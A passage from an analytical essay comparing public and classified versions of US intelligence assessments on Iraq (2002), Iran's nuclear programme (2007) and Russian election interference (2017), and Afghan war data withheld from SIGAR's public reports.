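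The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting that Iraq still had banned weapons. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before and had spent years obstructing inspectors. But the suspicion became a presumption, and some analysts took evidence against it as a sign of successful Iraqi deception. Almost everything they knew about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons factories came from a single source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The estimate also did not make clear to readers how thin the evidence was.

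The classified estimate was misleading too. Its key judgments and those of the white paper both state, without qualification, that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." According to Kerr, the Senate committee found that this sentence overstated what analysts believed. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee's staff that the sentence should have included caveats that appeared in the body of the estimate. A State Department analyst complained that the rush had left no time to make the key judgments match the back of the document, and that many readers never read past them.

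Doubts therefore disappeared at several stages. Some in the raw intelligence never reached the estimate, some appeared in its body but not its key judgments, and others appeared in the key judgments but not in the white paper. Comparing the secret and public texts can reveal only the last kind. To find the others, the Senate committee's staff had to go through the underlying reports, and the agencies initially gave them about 15,000 pages.

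### How the gap came to light

Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee already had the classified estimate when the white paper appeared, and they immediately protested that the paper was slanted towards the administration's view. Senator Bob Graham, then the committee's chairman, wrote to Tenet the same day asking for more material that senators could use in open debate.

Tenet replied three days later, before the vote. His *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* (2002) disclosed the judgment that Iraq appeared for now to be "drawing a line short of" terrorist attacks on the United States. It also released an exchange from a secret hearing, in which Senator Carl Levin asked how likely Saddam Hussein was to start an attack with weapons of mass destruction if he did not feel threatened. A senior intelligence official thought the likelihood was low in the foreseeable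 future. If the United States attacked first, the official thought the likelihood that Saddam would use chemical or biological weapons was "pretty high".

This was an important correction to the phrase about the homeland, and it suggests that the judgments had not been too sensitive to publish. But Tenet did not mention the dissents on the tubes, the nuclear programme or the unmanned aircraft. He also added a list of reported contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which helped the administration's case. The same day, President Bush warned in a televised speech that Iraq could decide "on any given day" to give a biological or chemical weapon to terrorists.

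The general public could not compare the white paper with the estimate until July 2003, months after the invasion. That month the administration released the estimate's key judgments and a few other paragraphs in response to criticism of its claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Carnegie published its comparison in March 2004, and the Senate committee published its own in July 2004.

Most of the estimate was still secret at that point. The National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004) reports that the copy the CIA sent in response to a freedom of information request had text on only 14 of its 93 pages, and nearly all of that text was already public. The Senate committee also had to negotiate redactions to its own report. According to press accounts, the CIA first wanted to remove about half of it, and the two sides settled on 16 percent.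 The committee's conclusions about the white paper came out in full, but the discussion after them was blacked out because the committee had withheld those pages from the CIA until publication to keep the agency from responding first.

As Priest observed, the distortions would have been much harder to detect if senators hadn't insisted on an estimate. The white paper was already in preparation, and the CIA could have published it with no authoritative secret text to check it against.

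### Whether a faithful summary would have changed the vote

Every member of Congress could read the full estimate before the vote, but few did, though the exact number is disputed. In April 2004 the Washington Post, citing congressional aides who safeguarded the document, reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. According to The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 of the senators who had voted, less than a quarter of the Senate, claimed to have read all of it when a Washington newspaper asked them in 2007. A spokeswoman for the committee's chairman said there was no record of who had. In *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, Brooks Jackson of FactCheck.org suspected that the higher figure was inflated, because by 2007 it was embarrassing to admit to not having read the estimate.

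Those who did read it drew different conclusions. Graham found it "pocked with dissent" and voted against the war, and Senator Patrick Leahy also cited it as a reason for voting no. Senator Joseph Biden reported reading it and voted yes. Senator Pat Roberts said the estimate had convinced him that Iraq had the weapons. Many of those who did not read it relied on briefings from senior officials, and a better public summary might have influenced them less than those briefings did.

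A faithful summary would also have given the administration some strong support, because it would have included the agencies' high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department and the Air Force disputed particular pieces of evidence, but both endorsed the main judgments on the nuclear and biological programmes. In a 2006 talk published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, Pillar guessed that an estimate free of political influence would have differed in wording, caveats and emphasis but not in its fundamental judgments. He also believed that the administration had decided on war well before the estimate, which it never asked for.

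Congress would probably still have authorised the war if the public summary had been faithful, but such a summary could have had more effect on the argument about urgency. Voters would have known in October 2002 that the government's own nuclear experts doubted the best physical evidence for a nuclear programme, and that the agencies had little confidence in their judgments about an attack on the homeland. Journalists and outside scientists would have had about five months before the invasion to press officials on those points. International inspectors reported shortly before the war that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and people who already knew about the dissents might have taken that report more seriously.

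Roberts, who chaired the committee by 2004, went further. If Congress had known before the vote what the committee had since learned about the intelligence, he told a television interviewer, "I doubt if the votes would have been there". But the committee had learned that much of the intelligence didn't support the estimate's conclusions, and legislators couldn't have learned that from even the most careful summary of the estimate.

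## The 2007 Iran nuclear estimate and its published key judgments

A public version can mislead people even when it repeats the secret text almost word for word. This happened in December 2007, when the Bush administration published the key judgments of a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear activities. Intelligence agencies had written them for senior officials who already knew the subject. Many other readers took them to mean that Iran had stopped working towards a bomb, which was not quite what the agencies had concluded.

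### What the administration published

The full estimate had 140 pages and almost 1,500 source notes. The administration released about three pages of key judgments, along with a note on its scope, an explanation of terms such as "moderate confidence", and a table comparing the new judgments with those of 2005. In the first judgment of the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), the agencies stated with high confidence that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". In the same sentence they added, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at least "keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons".

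In 2005 the agencies had expressed high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons", and a June 2007 draft contained much the same judgment. *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a case study by the political scientist Gregory Treverton (2013) for the CIA, describes how new intelligence then led the drafters to start over. They reassessed the old evidence along with the new, considered whether Iran had planted the new material, and added an annex of alternative explanations. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council, said in an interview (Fingar and Bruno, *Fingar*) that three teams had checked for deception and ruled it out.

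The published judgments barely differed from the classified ones. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, told Treverton that the Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, had made only tiny changes, of the "happy changed to glad" kind. Congress had received the classified estimate two days before publication, so some legislators could compare the two. Senators questioned McConnell in February 2008, in a session excerpted in Iran Watch's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Hearing* (2008), and their complaints were about emphasis and presentation.

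The published pages were far from a complete guide to the rest of the estimate. According to Fingar's lecture *Reducing Uncertainty* (2009), the full text dealt at length with uranium enrichment and missiles, and also covered how long Iran would need to turn highly enriched uranium into a weapon, which the published part did not.

### How the footnote changes the headline

A footnote to the first sentence of the key judgments defined "nuclear weapons program" as work on designing and building a weapon, plus any covert conversion and enrichment of uranium. The definition excluded Iran's declared civil work on conversion and enrichment. Most people would take the term more broadly, to mean everything a country does to get a bomb.

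That exclusion matters because centrifuges that make fuel for a power station can also make highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Getting enough of this material is the slowest step, so it largely determines how soon a country could have a weapon. Iran was openly installing centrifuges at its Natanz plant.

Without the footnote, the key judgments seem to say that Iran stopped trying to build a bomb in 2003. The footnote limits that finding to warhead design and secret uranium enrichment. Iran was still openly developing the means to produce enriched uranium, the hardest ingredient of a bomb to make. The table shows what the footnote's definition covered.

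| Activity | Part of the "program" as defined? | Agencies' view |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design and weaponization | Yes | Halted in autumn 2003; not restarted by mid-2007 (moderate confidence) |
| Covert uranium conversion and enrichment | Yes | Probably halted after the 2003 decision; probably not restarted by mid-2007 |
| Declared enrichment | No | Resumed in January 2006; significant progress in 2007, despite technical problems |
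| Ballistic missiles | No | Absent from the key judgments; McConnell later testified that this work was continuing |

The agencies' timeline had hardly changed either. They thought it possible but very unlikely that Iran would have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by late 2009, and that it would probably be able to produce enough between 2010 and 2015. Their view of Iran's intentions had changed much more. They now thought Iran was "less determined to develop nuclear weapons" than they had been judging since 2005, and more open to outside pressure. Readers who took the estimate as good news therefore had some reason to, but many of them missed how much danger remained.

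Readers could easily miss the footnote. *Policy Disruption by NIE* (2008), a critique published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, said that it "carries a bombshell". The New York Sun's *U.S. Spy Chief Retreats on Iran Estimate* (2008) begins by describing an assessment that Iran "had halted its nuclear program", omitting the word "weapons", although it later distinguishes warhead design from enrichment. At the press briefing on the day of release, Hadley began with Iran's covert programme, but reporters first asked why the government had been wrong for two years. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory".

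McConnell told the senators that the drafters had put the footnote on the front page "so everybody would see it", and had joined the warning about Iran's options to the first sentence with a semicolon for the same reason. A year later, in Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell (Excerpts)* (2009), he complained of having read countless times that Iran had cancelled its nuclear weapons programme. He said the estimate reported only that Iran had halted warhead design. His correction was too narrow, because the footnote also covered secret enrichment. McConnell had signed the estimate and still misdescribed it, so it is understandable that other readers would too.

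Treverton thought the text needed a "flashing light warning" that it was not about Iran's civil programme, the main target of American policy and United Nations sanctions. He pointed out that the key judgments never explained that getting fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb, determined how soon Iran could build one. McConnell said that a version written for the public would have begun by listing the three parts of a nuclear weapons programme (fissile material, a warhead and a means of delivery) and then said which one had stopped. That explanation would have taken two or three sentences and revealed nothing secret.

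### Confidence and disagreement in the published text

The published judgments stated uncertainty much more openly than the 2002 white paper on Iraq. Nearly every one had a confidence level, and the agencies admitted they did not know whether Iran then intended to develop nuclear weapons.

The key judgments also named the agencies that disagreed. All the agencies had high confidence that the halt had lasted at least several years. But the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which produced the estimate, had only moderate confidence that the halted activities made up Iran's entire nuclear weapons programme. They were confident that the work they knew about had stopped, but less confident that they knew about all of it. This substantially qualifies the opening sentence of the key judgments.

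The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about timing, judging that Iran was unlikely to be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium before 2013 because of "foreseeable technical and programmatic problems". The published explanation for the other disagreement was "intelligence gaps discussed elsewhere in this Estimate", meaning the pages that stayed secret. Readers could see who had doubts and roughly how strong they were, but could not judge whether the gaps were serious.

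### McConnell's policy and its reversal

The drafters had good reason to think the public would never see their work. On October 24, 2007, McConnell issued a memorandum stating that key judgments "should not be declassified" and that nobody should draft an estimate with a predisposition to release them. His main reason, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates* (2007), was that analysts who expected publication might "adopt less bold approaches" or change how they described events. Government Executive's *Keeping Secrets* (2008) reports that he also worried about exposing sources and methods and about politics skewing the results, and that he wrote that the risk of a leak was not reason enough to declassify.

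On November 27 the heads of the intelligence agencies met to approve the Iran estimate. They first decided not to release any of it. They then moved the 2003 halt to the first sentence, because it was the most important change since 2005 and new analytic standards required them to call attention to changed judgments. This made sense for expert readers, who would know that enrichment was continuing.

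McConnell briefed President Bush the next day, and the key judgments were public by December 3. The participants gave several reasons:

- McConnell and his predecessor, John Negroponte, had made public statements about Iran that the agencies no longer believed. In a *Statement by the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence* (2007), McConnell's deputy, Donald Kerr, said that release would ensure "an accurate presentation is available".
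- The United States had used the earlier assessments to persuade other governments to act against Iran. Fingar thought it had some responsibility to tell them that its view had changed.
- Hadley expected members of Congress to compare the new estimate with the 2005 one and accuse the administration of withholding information.
- Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney expected a leak. Bush wrote that he wanted to "shape the news stories with the facts".

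In October, McConnell had ruled out the last of these reasons. The first, which the memorandum had not addressed, is better. An agency that has told the public one thing and now believes another has to correct the record or leave people misinformed.

In its 2007 defence authorization act, Congress had also called for an estimate on Iran with an unclassified summary of the key judgments, so far as the protection of sources allowed. Secrecy News' *Defense Contracting in Iraq, and More from CRS* (2007) pointed this out the day after the key judgments were released, and called the release a "policy pirouette". If the drafters had planned for that summary from the start, they could have written it for outsiders.

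By the time Bush decided to publish the key judgments, McConnell had already signed the classified version. McConnell said later that any change would have brought endless accusations of manipulation, and described his position with the words "Now I'm trapped." Hadley also felt unable to change the judgments, because Congress could compare the versions. The memory of the Iraq white paper discouraged officials from adding even harmless explanations. They could have left the judgments unchanged and attached a separate, clearly labelled introduction for the public, though critics might have called that spin too.

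Accounts differ on who was responsible for the release. Kerr's statement presented it as a decision coordinated with senior policymakers, in which the agencies chose what to declassify. Fingar said the White House had ordered the release but declined to take responsibility for it, which left the agencies open to the charge of trying to sabotage plans for an attack on Iran. Bush's account supports Fingar's claim that the decision came from the White House.

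How much the estimate harmed diplomacy is also disputed. Bush thought momentum for new sanctions faded afterward, and Gregory Schulte, a former American ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, said nothing had done more to set back his work there. But by late January 2008 the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany had agreed on a draft of further sanctions, so the estimate seems to have slowed the push for sanctions without ending it.

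### Whether expecting publication distorts an estimate

McConnell's argument about boldness had some support. In Dawn's *US intelligence discontinues publication of reports*, another deputy, David Shedd, said the prospect of outside scrutiny made analysts less willing to give candid opinions. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who advised the CIA on declassification, thought it was hard to write a summary without wondering "How is this sentence going to read in The New York Times?" Michael Tanji, an intelligence veteran who had contributed to several estimates, replied that "public opinion does not enter into the calculus".

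The Iran estimate can't show whether expecting publication makes analysts more timid, because the analysts who wrote it expected it to stay secret. Their first sentence was bold, as McConnell's theory predicts. But Fingar said that if they had expected publication, they would have changed the framing and kept the judgments. A sentence explaining that enrichment was continuing would have made the text clearer without making it more timid.

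Political pressure could, however, do harm by influencing how an estimate is framed, even if every judgment stays the same. Senator Christopher Bond, the Senate committee's senior Republican, thought the main news was the confirmation that Iran had had a nuclear weapons programme at all. An estimate that opened with that confirmation would have been just as accurate and would have helped the administration's case for sanctions. Drafters who know that the public will read their first sentence have to choose between such openings.

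Treverton concluded that analysts should assume key judgments will become public and write them with enough context, without softening bad news. This seems right for controversial subjects, where secrecy is unlikely to last. The Carnegie Endowment noted that an official summary may protect the agencies against misleading leaks.

The stronger case for publication is that the public needs a way to check what officials say publicly. Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' secrecy project, argued that the agencies' view could not stay hidden while presidential advisers were suggesting that an attack on Iran might be imminent. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, the political scientist Micah Zenko argued similarly about any preventive war and wanted the dissents published along with the judgments.

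Publishing an estimate has drawbacks. Bond warned that once the government has published one, it may have to publish another whenever the situation changes. Some weapons experts feared that Iran would now find and close off the agencies' sources. But much of the detail about those sources, including intercepted phone calls and a captured laptop, came from officials' interviews with journalists, not from the key judgments.

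In a later essay, *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, Fingar accepted Bush's reason for releasing the judgments but argued for delaying publication of most assessments and protecting analysts' identities, since some analysts had faced personal attacks. Delay is reasonable when officials haven't relied on an assessment in public. In this case, a delay would have left the 2005 judgment as the government's public position during a debate about war.

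### What later evidence showed about the 2003 halt

The main finding has held up. Treverton reported that new information and fresh reviews of older information tended to confirm the halt, and that intelligence leaders repeated the estimate's conclusions many times up to early 2012. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2010 that the estimate's "bottom line assessments" still held true. The agencies reportedly finished an update in February 2011, and the DNI, James Clapper, continued to tell Congress that Iran was keeping its options open. In an essay written twelve years after the estimate, Fingar said that the agencies had revalidated its key findings several times.

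The agencies that made the original judgment also conducted these reviews, though after Iraq they had reasons to look hard for mistakes. The reviews also don't settle why Iran stopped. The 2007 estimate attributed the halt mainly to international pressure after Iran's secret nuclear work was exposed, whereas Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, suggested that the American invasion of Iraq had frightened Iran's leaders. A halt in 2003 also doesn't rule out a later restart. In January 2009, McConnell had no evidence of a restart, but he personally believed that Iran intended to have nuclear weapons.

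Officials' wording later improved. In Iran Watch's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Hearing*, an excerpt from a later session on worldwide threats, the halt is described as applying to "some aspects of the program", so listeners can tell without a footnote that other parts continued.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the bombing of Iranian nuclear facilities, saying he believed Iran was close to having a weapon. The journalist Shane Harris reported in *Trump Changed. The Intelligence Didn't* (2025) that the American assessment of Iran's nuclear intentions had stayed "remarkably consistent" throughout Trump's confrontations with the country.

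## The January 2017 assessment of Russian election interference

The Iran estimate was not written for the public, but President Obama asked for a public version of the Russia assessment from the start. On December 6, 2016, four weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Obama told James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, to gather everything the agencies knew about Russian interference in the campaign. He wanted one version for briefing Congress and another for the public, both before he left office on January 20. The agencies produced an Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA), a joint assessment that they usually finish faster than a National Intelligence Estimate. Its public version was much more open about disagreement than the Iraq white paper, but it did not indicate that there was a secret annex, which was still in dispute in 2026.

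### The versions and how they were related

Officials produced at least three versions of the assessment. The most secret, the "Memorandum to the President", was dated December 30, 2016. According to the fourth volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the administration released a classified version on January 5, 2017, and a declassified one the next day.

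ODNI's *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017) is the public version of a classified assessment. A notice on each page states that its conclusions are "identical to those in the highly classified assessment" but that it lacks the full supporting information. The report acknowledges only "minor edits purely for readability and flow". This commitment was useful because any legislator with access to the classified text could check it. The main disputes since then have been about the evidence and the judgments themselves, not about whether the public version reproduced those judgments accurately.

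### The split over one judgment

The agencies had high confidence that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Trump's opponent, Hillary Clinton. They were equally confident that he had developed "a clear preference" for Trump. The CIA and the FBI also had high confidence that Putin and his government "aspired to help" Trump's chances when possible by discrediting Clinton, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence in that judgment.

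Anyone could therefore see which agency had doubts, about which sentence, and roughly how strong those doubts were. The public text also defined "we" as only those three agencies, so a careful reader could work out that the State Department's intelligence bureau had taken no part.

The public text did not explain why the NSA was less sure. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) gave the reasons eight years later. The first draft had assigned a single high-confidence label to the "aspired" judgment and the judgments about Russia's other goals. At a meeting on December 19, the NSA and a few other participants objected that the "aspired" judgment had few sources and little corroboration, and that a different reading was possible. The drafters then separated that judgment from the rest.

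The judgment about Putin's intentions depended on a single highly classified CIA report and on inferences from Russian officials' public behaviour and state media. Outsiders would have struggled to guess this from the public note on sources, which said that "many" of the key judgments relied on reporting from multiple sources. Officials had a good reason to be vague, since admitting that they had only one report might have helped Russia find its source.

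Some dissent did not appear even in the secret text. On December 30 the two leaders of the CIA centre responsible for Russia urged the agency's director, John Brennan, to remove the "aspired" judgment. They thought it was weakly supported and unnecessary, and warned, correctly, that it would "open up a line of very politicized inquiry". The assessment gave only one confidence level per agency, so the CIA's appeared as "high".

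The CIA's main authors had less than a week to draft the assessment, and other agencies had less than two days to coordinate it formally. The NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, complained to Brennan about the rushed schedule, which left NSA analysts not "fully comfortable" that they had checked all the intelligence. In ODNI's *DNI Clapper to NSA Director Rogers*, a later release of emails from the same month, Trump's intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, seized on Clapper's description of the work as a "team sport".

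### The secret annex on the Steele dossier

The public version has two annexes. Annex A is a 2012 paper on the Russian television channel RT, and Annex B explains terms such as "high confidence". In the Memorandum to the President, the explanation of those terms was Annex H, so there were at least eight annexes. The memorandum's Annex A was a two-page summary of the Steele dossier, a set of reports alleging close ties between Trump and the Kremlin. Officials relettered the annexes for the public version, so the lettering does not show that any were left out.

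Christopher Steele, the dossier's author, was a former British intelligence officer who ran a private firm and had an established relationship with the FBI. Clinton's campaign and the Democratic Party had funded his work. The Senate committee's *Review of the Intelligence Community Assessment*, which releases parts of the same fourth volume with fewer redactions, gives the fullest account of how his material got into the assessment.

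The CIA's drafters first heard of the dossier on December 20, when the FBI said it wanted the material included. Bill Priestap, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, argued that Obama had asked for everything the agencies had, including the FBI's material. But he also suggested that the FBI "didn't want to stand behind" the dossier. Brennan recalled FBI director James Comey adding that many people had already seen the dossier, and that he did not see how he could give the incoming president a report on Russian interference without mentioning it.

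CIA officials objected strongly. One senior official told Priestap that the CIA could not identify Steele's own sources, and Steele did not name them or say how reliable they were. A CIA analyst remembered "a bitter argument" over the FBI's wish to put Steele's material in the main text. On December 29 the CIA's head of analysis warned Brennan that including it in any form put "the credibility of the entire paper" at risk. The National Intelligence Council's officers thought it added nothing. The NSA had no role in the debate.

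The deputy directors of the CIA and the FBI settled on an annex the same day. Accounts of their bosses' positions differ. Comey told the Senate committee that he had been "agnostic" about where the material went, but according to the committee's chronology he was still insisting on December 28 that it go in the main text. Brennan told the committee that the CIA had pushed back but accepted the annex because it was separate from the assessment's judgments. The CIA's 2025 review portrays him as more willing, and quotes his written view that the information "warrants inclusion in the report". Both accounts of Brennan could be true if he opposed putting the dossier in the main text but favoured an annex.

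The annex warned about the material and said that analysts had not used it to reach their conclusions. It also noted that some of Steele's reporting was consistent with the assessment. It did not mention the clients who had paid for the work, and the Senate committee found no evidence that the analysts knew about its political origins.

On January 10, 2017, less than a week after the public version came out, CNN reported that intelligence chiefs had attached a two-page summary of the dossier's allegations to the classified assessment, and BuzzFeed News published the dossier. The public could then read the allegations, but the annex and its warnings remained classified.

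### Whether the dossier affected the judgments

The Senate committee concluded that analysts had not used Steele's information in the body of the assessment or to support any judgment, and everyone it interviewed agreed. Clapper testified that the material was not in the footnotes and was not an "organic" part of the assessment, though he conceded that this might be "a difference without a distinction".

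According to the CIA's review, the fourth bullet point supporting the "aspired" judgment in the most secret version referred readers to the annex. The reviewers thought this "implicitly elevated unsubstantiated claims to the status of credible supporting evidence". The bullet is hard to reconcile with the committee's statement that the material was not used in the body at all.

The dates suggest that the dossier did not produce the judgment. The draft the agencies discussed on December 19 already contained the word "aspired", and the authors learned of the dossier a day later. (Clapper remembered hearing of it from Brennan around December 15, so some agency heads knew earlier.) But a reader of the finished memorandum would have seen the dossier cited in support of the judgment, and may well have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

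Even cleared investigators had trouble finding out what the assessment relied on. In March 2017 the Senate committee received a summary of Steele's reports that was supposed to be the source for one footnote in the main text. Staff noticed that the document did not match the footnote and contradicted the agencies' assurances. The FBI withdrew it as a mistake, but did not supply the right document until late January 2018.

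### Three reviews of the assessment

Three groups with access to secret material have examined the assessment in detail:

| | Senate committee (2020) | CIA (2025) | House majority (released 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Both parties | CIA's analysis directorate | Republican staff |
| Access | Most secret version, source documents, interviews with drafters and agency heads | CIA material previously given to Congress | Cited raw intelligence and other documents; 20 interviews, few of them at the FBI |
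| Assessment overall | Sound | "Defensible", much of it strong | Most judgments sound |
| "Clear preference" | Supported | No separate criticism | Seriously flawed |
| "Aspired" | Both confidence levels reasonable | Merited moderate confidence, not high | Seriously flawed |

The House Intelligence Committee's majority staff began reviewing the assessment in 2017 under the committee's chairman, Devin Nunes. The majority says in the committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025) that the staff spent about 1,400 hours on the assessment and its sources, mostly in a vault at CIA headquarters, and reviewed more than a thousand documents. They waited nearly five months to interview its authors, and the FBI kept some 30 key people from speaking to them. They also complained that their computers were unreliable and that printing one colour copy of their report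 took 35 minutes.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025) stayed at the CIA for years after it was finished. John Ratcliffe, then the Director of National Intelligence, asked for a declassification review in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ratcliffe sends watchdog referral and begins declassification on classified House GOP report*. The report was not declassified until July 22, 2025.

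The review accepted most of the assessment's judgments, as Pentchoukov (2025) reported, but found that the ones about Putin's support for Trump broke several analytic standards. It focused on a sentence fragment in the key CIA report that described Trump as someone "whose victory Putin was counting on". According to passages quoted in Racket News' *Russiagate Explained*, the fragment might be garbled, and it was unclear how the information had been obtained. The fragment dated from July 2016, when the Republican nomination was still in some doubt, so it could have meant that Putin expected Trump to win the nomination.

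The CIA's reviewers also found the wording ambiguous, and quoted a senior operations officer as saying that "five people read it five ways". But after checking the raw intelligence, they found that the assessment's interpretation fitted it best, and they did not dispute the report's quality or credibility. They were more critical of the assessment for not mentioning that part of one credible report, along with a few others, suggested Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

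The Senate committee was more forgiving partly because it looked for intelligence supporting each line of analysis and asked whether analysts had been free to disagree. By that standard, a split between high and moderate confidence was a sign of healthy debate. The other two reviews instead checked whether the evidence met the agencies' written standards, under which a judgment that relies on one ambiguous report shouldn't get high confidence. I find that criticism of the high-confidence label persuasive, but it doesn't show that the judgment was fabricated.

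None of the reviewers was ideally placed. The Senate committee had to trust the agencies to describe their most sensitive information accurately. The House staff were all from the president's party and could see only the raw reports that officials chose to show them. The CIA was reviewing its own work, on the orders of Ratcliffe, by then its director. Stars and Stripes (2025) described him as a vocal Trump supporter when he was in Congress. His support for Trump makes the CIA's conclusion that the assessment was defensible more credible, because Trump did not want to hear it.

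### How officials presented the findings

When Ratcliffe released the CIA review in July 2025, he didn't mention that it supported the assessment's overall conclusion, according to The Japan Times. The researcher Renée DiResta accused him in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’* (2025) of encouraging the rewriting of history.

Gabbard went further with the House report. Her office's announcement, ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025), said it showed that the Obama administration had "manufactured" an assessment "they knew was false". This is difficult to reconcile with the report itself, which found most of the assessment's judgments sound. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) called her accusation of a treasonous conspiracy "as dangerous as it is baseless". Both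 reviews were now public, so journalists could at least compare these announcements with them.

The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Obama-era officials, the Daily Herald reported. A Florida grand jury subpoenaed Brennan in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026). His lawyers expected charges in two investigations, Deese (2026) reported in *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases*.

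### Whether an annex was the right place for the dossier

The annex was a compromise between officials who wanted the dossier in the assessment and those who wanted it left out, and it had some merit. One CIA analyst pointed out that the dossier was already circulating. If the assessment had ignored it, readers might have thought that the agencies had secretly relied on it or didn't know it existed. An annex with a clear warning dealt with both problems, at least for people who were allowed to read it.

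But putting the dossier in an annex made it part of an authoritative document, although the CIA's own analysts would never have included it in a CIA report. Anyone who later wanted to discredit the assessment could point to the dossier, and officials who wanted to defend the assessment had to explain a text that the public couldn't see. The bullet point in the main text undermined their best defence, which was that the annex was completely separate.

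A separate memorandum would probably have been better. The FBI's strongest reason for including the dossier was to make sure Trump knew about it. That required very few readers, but even the most secret version of the assessment went to more than 200 officials.

Telling the public would have been harder. Officials could have added a line to the public version saying that a classified annex contained unverified material that analysts had not relied on. Before the dossier was published on January 10, however, that line would have prompted a search for unconfirmed, damaging allegations about a president-elect. After that date, this objection was much weaker, and officials could have published the annex's warnings without confirming any of its claims.

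## Afghan war data moved into a classified annex

Officials can also use a classified annex to withdraw information that used to be public. For years, an American watchdog published quarterly figures on the Afghan army and police. Between 2015 and 2019, military commanders made many of these figures secret, released some again, and stopped producing one set. The watchdog told readers what it could no longer publish, so these gaps are unusually easy to trace.

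### SIGAR and its quarterly reports

Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to oversee American spending on rebuilding the country. John Sopko, its head since 2012, told a November 2017 hearing that SIGAR did not belong to any department and was the only inspector general that could report on every aspect of reconstruction (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Overview of 16 Years of Involvement in Afghanistan*, 2018). By then the United States had provided about $121 billion for reconstruction, more than 60 percent of which had gone to the Afghan forces.

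Every quarter SIGAR sent the military and other agencies a list of questions, wrote a report from their answers, and gave the military a draft to check for errors. The law required a public report and allowed a classified annex. SIGAR wrote both, so an overseer with security clearance could tell the public what had changed, but it couldn't declassify anything the military had marked secret.

The restrictions came in four steps:

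| Date | What the public lost | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 31 answers, on subjects such as strength, attrition, equipment and training (moved to annex) | Insurgents could use the data | Mostly declassified within days |
| October 2017 | Casualties, exact strength, attrition, equipment readiness, performance assessments (moved to annex) | Afghan request for casualties; new reading of a NATO guide for the rest | Exact strength public again by April 2018 |
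| January 2018 | Control of districts, population and land (moved to annex) | None at first, then "human error" | Released in February 2018 |
| Early 2019 | The same control data (ended altogether) | Little use to the commander; uncertain models | No replacement |

### The 31 questions of January 2015

At the start of 2015, NATO replaced its combat mission in Afghanistan with Resolute Support, a smaller mission to train and advise Afghan forces. The new command promptly classified the kind of information SIGAR had published for six years, so SIGAR moved its analysis to its first classified annex. SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2015) lists in an appendix the 31 questions whose answers SIGAR could no longer publish.

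Some of those questions were about information an enemy could plausibly use, such as the number of soldiers in each army corps and the number of pilots trained for each type of aircraft. Others were about what the United States had spent on soldiers' food and literacy classes, and one was a request for photographs suitable for publication.

General John Campbell, who led the mission, wrote that opposing forces could use the information to "sharpen their attacks". According to Stars and Stripes (2015), he refused to explain why such sensitive information had been unclassified for the previous six years. On February 1, two days after the report came out, he gave Sopko binders of newly declassified material. The command kept back only a few items, which is much easier to defend. They included strength by army corps, the number of trained pilots and the operations of a special aviation unit.

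After the reversal, SIGAR (2015) was about to publish the restored figures in a supplement when Campbell reported an "accounting error" in earlier numbers for the Afghan army. The old numbers showed the army losing 16,336 people in a single quarter, but the corrected ones spread a similar loss over three quarters. The military had found the mistake the previous September and given the right numbers to the Pentagon, but not to SIGAR.

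The wrong numbers were already in the classified annex that SIGAR had sent to Congress, and the military had reviewed drafts containing them without objecting. Campbell corrected them only hours before SIGAR was due to publish. The timing may have been a coincidence, but people probably check a number more carefully when it will be public.

### The wider restrictions of October 2017

The military restricted the data again in 2017. SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2017) listed nine questions that SIGAR could no longer answer precisely in public. A separate table, SIGAR (2017), recorded each measure's level of secrecy, the official justification and roughly how long the figure had been public.

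SIGAR received 26 of the table's 33 entries as unclassified on September 21, and the military retroactively classified those 26 on October 15, two weeks before the report came out. Some overall strength figures had been public since 2009, and attrition rates (how fast the forces lose people) since 2013.

SIGAR could still publish approximate strength figures, but rounding can hide a small change. In the corrected 2014 data, for example, the army shrank from 171,601 to 169,203 in one quarter, but both figures round to 170,000 to the nearest ten thousand.

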